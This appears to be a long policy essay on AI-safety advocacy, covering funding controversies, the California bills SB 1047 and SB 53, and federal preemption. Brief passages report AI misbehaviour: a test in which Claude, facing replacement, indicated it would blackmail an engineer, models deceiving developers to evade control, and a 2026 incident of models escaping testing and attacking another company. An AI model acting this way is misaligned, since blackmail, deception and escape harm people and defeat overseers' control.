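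Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million. Anthropic's president was married to a former head of Open Philanthropy, and another member of the foundation's staff sat on Anthropic's board. A senator would have had good reason to ask about these ties. Still, the suggestion that the network wanted licensing in order to profit from it was weak. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his investment into philanthropy, and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Bordelon cited no evidence that a fellow had lied to a senator or taken orders from the foundation.

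### How opponents used the story

The accusation grew as others repeated it. Four days after Bordelon's article, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *Fortune* that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". In January 2024, VentureBeat quoted Bordelon's later reporting, in which an unnamed biosecurity researcher described "an epic infiltration" of policy circles.

Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, then used the reporting against President Biden's executive order on AI. In a letter of 1 July 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he cited Bordelon for "reasonable concerns" that AI fellows were serving their funders rather than the public. Two pages later he concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy "from the inside". He wrote to four federal agencies in all, and the committee blamed the companies in the title of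 its press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin. Officials*.

Cruz went further in his next letter, to RAND's chief executive (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). POLITICO had reported in December 2023 that RAND staff supplied substantial drafts for section 4 of the order, which made developers of powerful models send the government their safety test results. RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations. Cruz called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", citing a February 2024 POLITICO article on lobbying by "AI doomsayers". This was wrong, since the foundation had given money to OpenAI and its own money came from Moskovitz. Cruz also tied RAND to government censorship of social media and called the order's safety standards "woke", which made the testing rule part of an older fight between the parties.

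Cruz later asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign organisations should have registered as foreign agents. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he singled out the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that had helped host a conference in San Francisco and had lobbied American officials.

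POLITICO's reporting probably gave opponents of the order better arguments without creating many new opponents. Cruz already opposed AI regulation and would surely have attacked the order without it. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Republicans had plenty of other objections to it.

The people closest to the fellows mostly supported them. Heinrich's office said it benefited from fellows' expertise, and the Senate Commerce Committee, where Cruz was the senior Republican, had hired its own Horizon fellow full-time. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, written about two years after Bordelon's article, counted nine fellows placed with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats. Horizon therefore kept its access to both parties. The coverage mainly hurt the policies and other groups,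 which now had to explain where their money came from. A week after the first story, for example, the founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation assured Semafor, in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (2023), that he was funding the group entirely himself.

The accusation also persisted. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, and Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving that November. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) still repeated the accusation, this time about Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown academic who had joined Biden's White House. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff.

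More openness would have satisfied Skaggs, who wanted "full disclosure" of who was behind the fellows, but not Stretton, who thought the fellows shouldn't work on their funder's issues at all.

### The argument for candour

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks advocates damage their own cause by hiding what worries them most. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", perhaps starting in as little as three years.

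Soares concludes that advocates often raise a concern they expect to be more palatable instead of the one that really motivates them, and that they often misjudge what lawmakers will accept. He also thinks the substitute does harm because it uses up the meeting, steers the lawmaker towards a lesser problem, and makes it awkward to come back a year later and say that everyone may die.

Soares adds that people can tell when an advocate is holding something back. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill that he describes as more or less a requirement for annual safety reports, to be much more explicit about extinction. He thinks it looks "fishy" to ask for an annual report if you believe everyone is going to die. Cruz and JD Vance described AI regulation as helping China or protecting big companies, and he thinks politicians will naturally suspect such motives if nobody tells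 them the real reason.

This is the weakest part of Soares's argument. Cruz and Vance might have said the same things about any regulation, including a bill that mentioned extinction in its first line. Soares admits that he and a friend who helped draft the bill each took its defeat as support for what they already believed. The Horizon story is better evidence that unstated motives come out, but they came out because a reporter read websites and emails, not because a senator sensed that a fellow was being evasive. An advocate who is good at hiding a motive in conversation should worry more about written records than about a senator's intuition.

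García Martínez gives a more practical reason for the same advice. She tells advocates not to change their message to please one party or avoid upsetting someone, because it will become obvious that they tell different people different things. Her rule is "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." Lawmakers talk to each other and would soon notice an inconsistent message, which would hurt her campaign because it depends on supporters introducing her to colleagues.

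Soares also argues that lawmakers treat an adviser's confidence as a kind of evidence, because most of them can't judge a technical argument about AI and so watch the person making it. If an adviser seems ashamed of the idea that AI could kill everyone, they will treat it as shameful, and if she treats it as an obvious and serious threat, they are more likely to take it seriously. García Martínez partly disagrees. Her listeners in parliament are surrounded by people trying to influence them, and she finds that sounding sure there is "cheap and often suspect". She prefers advisers who say how certain they are and admit when a question is outside their expertise.

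The two views are closer than they look, since Soares says that by courage he means naming the real problem, not sounding arrogant. Anyone can sound confident without risk, so a lawmaker can learn little from an adviser's confidence. But an adviser who says "extinction" to a sceptical senator risks looking foolish, and her willingness to take that risk is some evidence that she is sincere, though not that she is right.

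Soares's last major argument is that legislators who think a bill is about one problem will shape it for that problem, and will readily trade away clauses whose purpose nobody has explained to them. He wanted SB 1047 to be a different bill, designed for the extinction threat, rather than the same bill with a more alarming preamble.

Export controls on advanced chips complicate the case for candour. The Washington Examiner notes that national security hawks and effective altruists both support them, the hawks because they want to keep China's military behind. People worried about AI catastrophe therefore got a policy they wanted on the strength of someone else's argument. Such an argument can work as long as it supports the same policies as their own, but the one about China gave American companies no reason to slow down and, if anything, a reason to hurry.

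### How good is Soares's evidence?

Soares's best evidence comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. Soares usefully says how many people they asked, which few advocates do.

Most elected officials declined to comment, however, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public. Their private praise shows that some lawmakers aren't put off by the extinction argument, but not that they will act on it. They seem to have made the same calculation about their own reputations that Soares criticises in advocates.

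One critic in the essay's comments argued that a more explicit SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched to supporting it. Soares replied that, as he remembered it, he had expected his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. That is a reasonable goal, but most people don't draft bills for that reason. The critic also thought that lawmakers had become more receptive mainly because AI had become more capable. Soares gave more credit to the people who had spent two years presenting them with blunt arguments and demonstrations. His friend argued that courage might not have worked in 2023 even though it worked in 2025.

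### Choosing which true thing to say first

Many honest advocates lead with something other than their deepest concern. A doctor who thinks smoking is a moral outrage can tell a finance minister what it costs the health service, and few people would call this deceit, because the minister needs a reason that bears on his job. Soares himself allows for some of this. The courageous advocate he describes tells a senator plainly what she believes, then offers to work with him wherever their interests overlap.

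Advocates can also earn trust on smaller matters. An adviser who gets the facts right about deepfakes will be more readily believed about superintelligence, and some lawmakers did back ControlAI on deepfakes before they backed it on superintelligence. Green-Lowe's modest proposal for audits won him meetings with more senior staff. If he had insisted on a ban, he might have been more candid about the scale of his worry, but he would have explained it to fewer people.

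Many groups that lead with present harms aren't hiding anything. In September 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen, the Algorithmic Justice League and others held a briefing on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights. Raji and Venkatasubramanian think talk of extinction is speculative, so a rule that advocates say what they believe would have them talk about bias and privacy, as they already do.

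Candour also doesn't always produce a simple warning. Another participant in the discussion thought that someone who puts the risk of disaster at around 25% couldn't honestly say only "this should stop", because a badly designed stop might make things worse. The participant compared that demand to the one made by Iranian leftists who confidently wanted the Shah gone and didn't foresee what would replace him. A careful answer from someone with that estimate is candid, even if it sounds like the hedging Soares dislikes.

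### Lying, omitting and ordering

People in these arguments often misunderstand each other because they use "honesty" to discuss three different practices. An advocate *lies* about her motive if she tells a senator that she cares only about children when she took the job because of extinction risk. She *omits* it if she talks about children and never mentions extinction. She merely *orders* her concerns if she starts with children but says in the same meeting, or when he asks, that she also fears extinction.

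García Martínez's rule forbids lying. It also forbids advocates from talking about extinction to one party and leaving it out for the other, because the listeners can compare what they were told. The rule lets advocates order their arguments differently for different audiences, as long as no listener would be surprised to hear any version of the pitch.

Soares's argument goes further. His examples of cowardice include a person who fears superintelligence but tells lawmakers only that everyone can agree AI-made bioweapons would be bad. This person leaves out their main fear but says nothing false. Soares also objects when someone who thinks the danger is large asks for attention "even if" the chance is very small. This comes close to lying, because the listener will reasonably assume that the speaker thinks the chance is very small. His worry about wasted time can even count against ordering,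 if the meeting ends before the adviser gets to her second point.

The claim about badly aimed laws concerns what a bill requires, not whether its supporters are honest. It therefore applies to all three practices and to people who are guilty of none of them, such as a bereaved parent with no other motive.

Bordelon's reporting on the Horizon fellowships mostly revealed omissions. Open Philanthropy had said publicly that it feared AI catastrophe, but its name was one step removed from the Senate offices, and it was vague about how much it was paying. Those omissions gave a hostile senator enough to use. An advocate who only changes the order in which she presents her concerns is much safer, because a reporter who investigates her has nothing to reveal.

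### Does moderate wording help?

Some advocates avoid the word "extinction" so that nobody can call them "doomers", a mocking name for people who expect AI to lead to catastrophe. Anthropic looks like a useful test because it sells AI to businesses and generally asks for much lighter rules than ControlAI does.

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's "AI czar", wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending the rules in a company's favour, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. He also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

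He was replying to a strongly worded essay by Clark. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, notes that Clark wrote of being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. 404 Media quotes a passage in which he also described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". But Clark asked only that AI companies be open about what they were building and listen to people's concerns.

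According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. A week later, Dario Amodei rebutted the charge and invoked Vance, by then the vice president, in his company's defence. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also took Anthropic's side (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

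The episode shows that a modest request doesn't protect a group that uses frightening words. Cruz's letters are better evidence on whether modest words do. Horizon maintained that it took no policy positions, but Cruz targeted programmes like it anyway. He also objected to the phrase "algorithmic discrimination" as "alarmist", although it describes a present harm unrelated to extinction, and he treated the order's concern with misinformation as a pretext for censorship. An advocate who had talked about bias instead of extinction would have faced a different accusation from the same senator.

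These targets all supported rules or had links to people who did. Sacks complained about state regulation in the same post. By 2026 opponents were applying the label to a whole field. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, attacked a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism" in remarks quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. A report from the Bull Moose Project put Moskovitz's renamed foundation at the centre of that network. Careful wording may still help with an undecided lawmaker, but it won't stop a determined opponent from calling its author a doomer.

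Legislators can distrust advocates' funding and still take the danger seriously. In July 2026 Rep. Lance Gooden's office published a letter asking the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked nonprofits and "obscure funding streams" in AI policy, with China as the main concern. Nathaniel Moran, one of the Republicans who signed it, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Lieu that same month.

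## California's SB 1047 and the charge of hypothetical harm

Soares thought the supporters of SB 1047 said too little about extinction, while many opponents thought the supporters were already preoccupied with far-fetched dangers. Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator who introduced the bill in February 2024, argued for it mainly by citing catastrophic risk. He didn't claim that AI might wipe out humanity, but opponents still called the danger hypothetical.

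### What counted as a critical harm

The final text, the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), was meant to prevent "critical harms". A harm qualified if an AI model caused or materially enabled it and it was one of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for
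- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model acting with limited human oversight, if its conduct would be a crime when done by a person with intent, recklessness or gross negligence
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

The bill set no minimum number of deaths for "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so harm from a chatbot repeating a chemistry textbook would not have counted.

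Neither this definition nor the bill's opening findings mention extinction. But the third item, written in the language of criminal law, covers an AI system that escapes its developer's control and does great damage.

The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. The developer then had to test the model, and could not release it if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, the developer also had to hire an independent auditor every year. If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest models covered, the maximum penalty was about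 $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat.

### How supporters explained it

Senator Scott Wiener's office listed the kinds of attack he wanted to prevent in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*: cyberattacks on infrastructure, the development of weapons, and "automated crime". Wiener also told KQED that he was only requiring companies to do safety testing they had already publicly promised. A legislator could accept the second argument without having any view on how dangerous AI was.

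Outside groups can formally sponsor bills in California, and three sponsored SB 1047. Economic Security California Action worried that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the computing power and large models that smaller firms needed. Encode Justice emphasised testing and cybersecurity. The third sponsor was the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, the political arm of the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, the center quoted that statement in its argument to the committee.

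Legislative staff were blunter than Wiener. The judiciary committee's staff wrote that regulation was especially urgent because of "existential risks". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) opens with a letter from current and former AI company employees warning of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". Staff repeated the phrase on the next page and called the bill a strong framework for oversight in the face of that danger. The committee still approved the bill by eight votes to none, with three members not voting, according to LegiScan's *Votes*, though the members may not have read the analysis closely.

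### Lofgren's letter

The best-known statement of the "hypothetical" charge came from Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents San Jose in Congress and was her party's senior member on the House science committee. In a letter to Wiener dated 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she wrote that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". She thought there was ample evidence of misinformation, discrimination, non-consensual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs, and that the bill largely ignored them.

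Lofgren made three other main objections in her letter. She argued that researchers hadn't yet developed the tests and standards developers would need to comply. She also warned that companies would stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, if they were liable for what strangers did with them, and that AI companies might leave California or withhold their products there. But she supported the bill's whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster.

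Wiener replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He complained that opponents dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" worried about "science fiction" threats like the *Terminator*. He wrote that the bill was about new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid or the banks, and that those other risks, whatever one thought of them, were "not the focus of this legislation". He cited the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected advanced models to be able to create novel pathogens soon, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified weapons as a potential threat from their models.

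That is a fair description of the text, but it leaves out why one of the sponsors wanted the bill. It also doesn't fully answer Lofgren. Wiener could dispute her description of the risks as "existential", but she had also written that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Wiener's evidence was mostly what experts expected and what companies were testing for. A bioweapons attack was easier to picture than extinction, but the danger was still in the future.

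Lofgren's complaint that the bill neglected present harms was weaker. Wiener pointed out that California's legislature usually considers proposals one at a time, and listed nine other AI bills then before it, on subjects such as deepfakes, election advertising and automated decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on known AI risks in the month before he vetoed SB 1047, so Wiener's bill hadn't kept the legislature from passing them.

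Lofgren was also partly wrong about the "kill switch". She feared that developers could turn off any AI system that other firms had built products on. The final text required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled, and Wiener told her that a developer wasn't responsible for shutting down a model it had released openly. Her worry about liability for open models was sounder. A developer still had to take reasonable care that modified copies of its model wouldn't cause critical harm, which is hard once other people have downloaded the model.

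### What industry objected to

Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the judiciary committee that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". Committee staff replied that leading scientists and the heads of AI companies had publicly warned of these threats, and quoted the extinction statement as proof. ControlAI's advisers later used the list of signatories in much the same way.

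Most of the industry's objections concerned the bill's terms and economic effects rather than whether the harms it addressed were hypothetical. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, objected to vague requirements, high compliance costs and liability for failing to foresee other people's misuse. It also argued that size was a poor measure of danger, because small models could be riskier than large ones. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the investment firm, told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's technological lead. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that an earlier version would make developers guarantee that nobody could misuse their models.

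The industry did find Lofgren's argument useful. Two days after she wrote to Wiener, the chamber's newsletter, CalChamber (2024), quoted her complaint about hypothetical risks. Wiener said that several of the technology companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the bills on present harms, so those companies had little right to make that complaint.

### The votes

The bill passed easily, but it lost support as the campaign against it grew. The Senate first approved it 32 to 1 in May 2024. In August it cleared the Assembly's appropriations committee along party lines, according to KQED. The full Assembly then passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate approved the final version 30 to 9, according to Wikipedia, though Wiener's office had announced the Assembly vote as 49 to 15.

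FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists at least two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, among the 48 in favour. Democrats held more than three-quarters of the Assembly's 80 seats, so at least a dozen Democrats must have voted no or not voted. In the Senate, the number of votes against rose from one to nine. Republicans held nine seats by then, so the later vote probably split close to party lines.

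The bill's most prominent critics in office were Democrats too. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley, wanted laws on misinformation, deepfakes and inequality, and thought SB 1047 would be ineffective and would punish small businesses, according to Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*. Eight House Democrats, including Lofgren and Khanna, wrote to Newsom urging a veto, which Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* calls an unusual move for members of Congress. The polarization in California was thus partly a split among Democrats, which advocates who worry about division between the two parties tend to overlook.

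### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His message to the Senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The Chamber of Commerce had argued much the same in the spring. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether an AI system was used in a risky setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it could curtail innovation.

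Newsom agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who said there was "no problem here to solve". But he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and he praised federal work to guard against "demonstrable risks to public safety", a phrase Lofgren had also used in her letter. House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) quotes her asking again for rules based on "empirical data", preferably federal ones.

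The bill's framing probably explains only a minor part of the opposition. If Wiener had defended the same bill by talking about deepfakes, Lofgren couldn't have called the harm hypothetical. But developers would still have faced audits, a ban on releasing some models, and liability for what others did with open ones, so the trade associations and investors would have had the same reasons to fight it. The charge of hypothetical harm mattered mainly because it gave Democrats a public-spirited reason to oppose a safety bill from their own party.

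### A lighter bill with a different case

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to report on how to regulate the most advanced models. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on some of its recommendations. Newsom signed the bill that September.

The new bill required far less of companies (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025).

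| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Mass casualties or, for cyberattacks and autonomous crime, $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | More than 10^26 operations, with the fullest duties only for companies earning over $500 million a year |
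| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Not banned |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training computing costs, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

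Supporters now talked about transparency. The sponsors' letter in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) used the experts' slogan, "trust but verify", and tied each main provision to a recommendation in the governor's report. The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund was no longer a sponsor. Wiener still argued that he was making companies keep their existing promises, but he could now also quote Newsom's experts, who saw growing evidence of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

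Committee staff also had better evidence in 2025 than in 2024, when they had relied heavily on open letters. They described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, and an Anthropic test in which Claude, told that it would soon be replaced, indicated that it would blackmail an engineer. The staff noted that researchers had set up these situations and that experts disagreed about the risk. They still mentioned the extinction statement, but only after the experiments.

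SB 53 attracted a broader coalition. The AI safety groups stayed, and Anthropic, the California Federation of Labor Unions and the University of California joined them. So did several groups concerned with children, including Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction, although the bill had no rules specifically about children. The Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, another trade group, had opposed the 2024 bill outright but opposed the new one unless Wiener amended it. The Senate passed an early version by 37 to 0, before the Assembly added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. The Assembly approved the fuller bill by 45 to 7, according to the count Senate staff recorded that evening.

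### What changed besides the words

Anthropic said it supported the new bill because it relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. The evidence, the sponsors and the political situation had changed too. Newsom had chosen the experts, so vetoing a bill based on their report would have been awkward. Congress had just considered discouraging states from regulating AI, so waiting for federal rules looked less sensible than it had in 2024. With so many changes at once, nobody can tell how many votes the new wording won.

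SB 53 is more explicit about loss of control than SB 1047 was, which critics of extinction-risk framing might not expect. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, and it requires companies to report some cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls. Chamber of Progress attacked the new bill for its "highly abstract risks" and "hypothetical scenarios". That criticism had been part of the case against SB 1047, but this time it didn't stop the bill. Legislators probably find it easier to accept a speculative danger when the law mostly requires companies to publish documents about it.

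Newsom's signing of SB 53 also casts doubt on his main stated reason for vetoing SB 1047, which was its focus on large models. SB 53 used the same computing threshold and reserved its fullest duties for an even narrower group of large companies. The Chamber of Commerce pointed out that small developers could still build dangerous models, and quoted the governor's own experts in support. If the focus on large models had been decisive in 2024, he should have objected to SB 53 as well. The experts' report and yearly reviews of which companies the law should cover may have satisfied him, but SB 53's lighter duties are a simpler explanation for why he signed it.

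The history of SB 53 also counts against Soares's claim that legislators trade away clauses mainly because nobody has explained what they are for. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits starting in 2030. The governor's experts had publicly argued for independent evaluation, but the legislature removed the requirement to satisfy opponents.

The lighter duties may matter for loss of control, the danger that extinction-focused advocates care about most. SB 1047 would probably have required OpenAI to file a report within 72 hours when its models escaped during testing in July 2026 and attacked another company, because the bill covered unrequested behaviour that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 counts a loss of control as reportable only if it kills or injures someone, so a company might not have to report a similar escape under that clause if nobody was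 hurt.

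## Leading with harm to children in the fight over state AI laws

Congress nearly blocked SB 53 before it reached Newsom. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The ban was an attempt at *preemption*, in which federal law overrides or bars state laws on the same subject, and it covered rules on catastrophic risk as well as chatbots and deepfakes. The groups that fought it in the Senate talked mainly about children, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. This is the best test so far of concrete-harms framing in Congress, although the margin of the vote is misleading.

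### A ban tied to broadband money

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, proposed the ban. Republicans put it in the budget bill because the Senate can pass such a bill by a simple majority. But the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that aren't about money. To get around that rule, Ted Cruz, who by then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal grants. A state that wanted a share of $500 million for AI would have to stop enforcing its AI laws.

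This backfired, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Advocates pointed out that far more money might be at stake. Encode (2025), which had sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice, argued that a state taking any of the $500 million would also risk its share of an existing $42.5 billion broadband programme. This meant that even senators with no opinion about AI had to consider the effect on rural internet access.

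Democrats all opposed the ban, according to *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Counting two independents, they held 47 Senate seats, so they needed only four Republicans to remove the ban.

### What the letters put first

Lawmakers from every state, 260 in all, asked Congress to drop the ban. A South Carolina Republican and a South Dakota Democrat led the effort. Encode's summary of their letter lists children's online safety first, followed by scams aimed at older people and risks to patients.

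Encode then organised its own letter with Common Sense Media, which advises parents on films and technology, and two other groups that campaign for young people. More than 140 organisations signed it on 27 June. They wrote about sexualised AI companions, deepfake pornography, and algorithms that show children videos about self-harm, and cited a finding that 15% of high school students knew a classmate who had been a victim of AI-generated sexual images. They didn't mention extinction, loss of control or biological weapons. The only item on their list that directly concerned the makers of the most advanced models was whistleblower protection, which was the core of SB 53 at the time.

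The letter's unusual mix of signatories included the American Federation of Teachers, the NAACP, and two conservative Christian groups, the Center for Arizona Policy and the Minnesota Family Council. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, shared the letter the next day and urged her colleagues to stand with the groups.

Republican state officials put states' authority ahead of harm to children in their arguments. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders on 27 June to say that Congress shouldn't take away states' power to protect their citizens, especially without a proper debate. They mentioned an Arkansas ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people, especially children, but only as one example of what states had done well. In Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had worked at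 Google, objected that ten years was "a lifetime in technology". Dan Knodl, a Wisconsin Republican, complained of Congress putting handcuffs on the states. These officials would probably have objected to a ban on state laws about almost any subject.

### Blackburn's deal

On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Cruz. The ban would last five years instead of ten and wouldn't apply to state laws on child safety or the use of artists' likenesses, an important subject in Nashville. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that she agreed partly because she thought it would help her Kids Online Safety Act get through Cruz's committee.

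The exemption didn't cover state laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and a law written specifically about chatbots or deepfakes burdens AI by design. LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis that night suggesting that the text might not do what Blackburn wanted, and advocates sent it to Senate leaders on Monday. More than 130 organisations made the same point in a second letter. James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, complained that the senators had written the new language "without our input" (Common Sense Media (2025)). Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office too.

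Cruz wouldn't delete the phrase, so Blackburn abandoned the deal. Late on Monday she joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing an amendment to remove the ban. Cruz voted for it too, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

Senator Blackburn said in her office's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) that the ban on state AI laws could have let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She also said Congress shouldn't stop states from acting until it had passed her children's bill and a privacy law. Her objection was to the timing of preemption, which she told The Washington Times (2026) she had supported since 2012.

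### How much was due to the children?

The decisions that mattered were Blackburn's and those of the few other Republicans who could have removed the ban with Democratic votes. By the time 99 senators voted to remove it, Cruz had given up on his own proposal, and a Republican who opposed removing it had nothing to gain by joining Tillis, so the vote doesn't show that all 99 were persuaded.

Child safety mattered to Blackburn. She accepted the ban when she thought children and artists were safe from it, and rejected it a day later when she learned that they weren't. But she had been hearing about harm to children for years, and the new information on Monday was a close reading of one clause. IAPP credits the second letter with her reversal. This could give some encouragement to advocates who think mostly about which argument to open with, since a lawyer's reading of the text was at least as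 effective here as a moving story.

Other Republicans had other reasons to oppose the ban. On Bannon's show, Davis called it an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", according to Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*. He also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral. The governors cared about states' rights, and anyone from a rural state could care about broadband. It was also easy to ask senators to remove the ban, because doing so kept the law as it was and didn't require them to support any regulation.

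Transformer thinks a ban covering only state laws on extreme risks, such as SB 1047, would probably have passed. Blackburn's compromise came close to testing this, but did not.

If Cruz had deleted the disputed phrase, Blackburn would presumably have kept to the deal. States could then have kept protecting children, but any state that took the money could not have enforced a law like SB 53 until 2030. Other Republicans might still have killed the ban, but harm to children would no longer have been a reason to oppose it. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a commentary on the vote by a writer worried about extinction, says that Blackburn focuses on the "wrong threats" but is right that Congress shouldn't stop others from doing a job it won't do itself.

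The ban's supporters seem to have drawn the same lesson as Transformer. They tried again in November 2025 through the annual defence bill. Attorneys general from 36 states and both parties objected, citing risks to children and older people, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). Congress left the ban out of that bill too. In December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override those laws but keep state protections for children.

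An offer like that could split the coalition, but Common Sense Media didn't accept it. When the White House published its proposals in March 2026, Steyer said in Common Sense Media's *Statement on New White House Legislative Recommendations on AI* (2026) that he "fundamentally" disagreed with preempting state "AI safety laws". The dispute was unresolved in late 2026, and states were still passing AI laws.

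### What the groups say about catastrophe

Encode is the most explicit of the three main groups about its priorities. Its page *Our values and priorities* lists preventing "AI-enabled catastrophe", including through loss of human control, first and keeping children safe online second. It also names Encode's funders, among them the Future of Life Institute. The page is more recent than the 2025 letters, but Encode had publicly sponsored SB 1047 in 2024. The letter of 27 June did not mention catastrophic risk, but a senator's aide could have discovered Encode's interest in it with a quick search.

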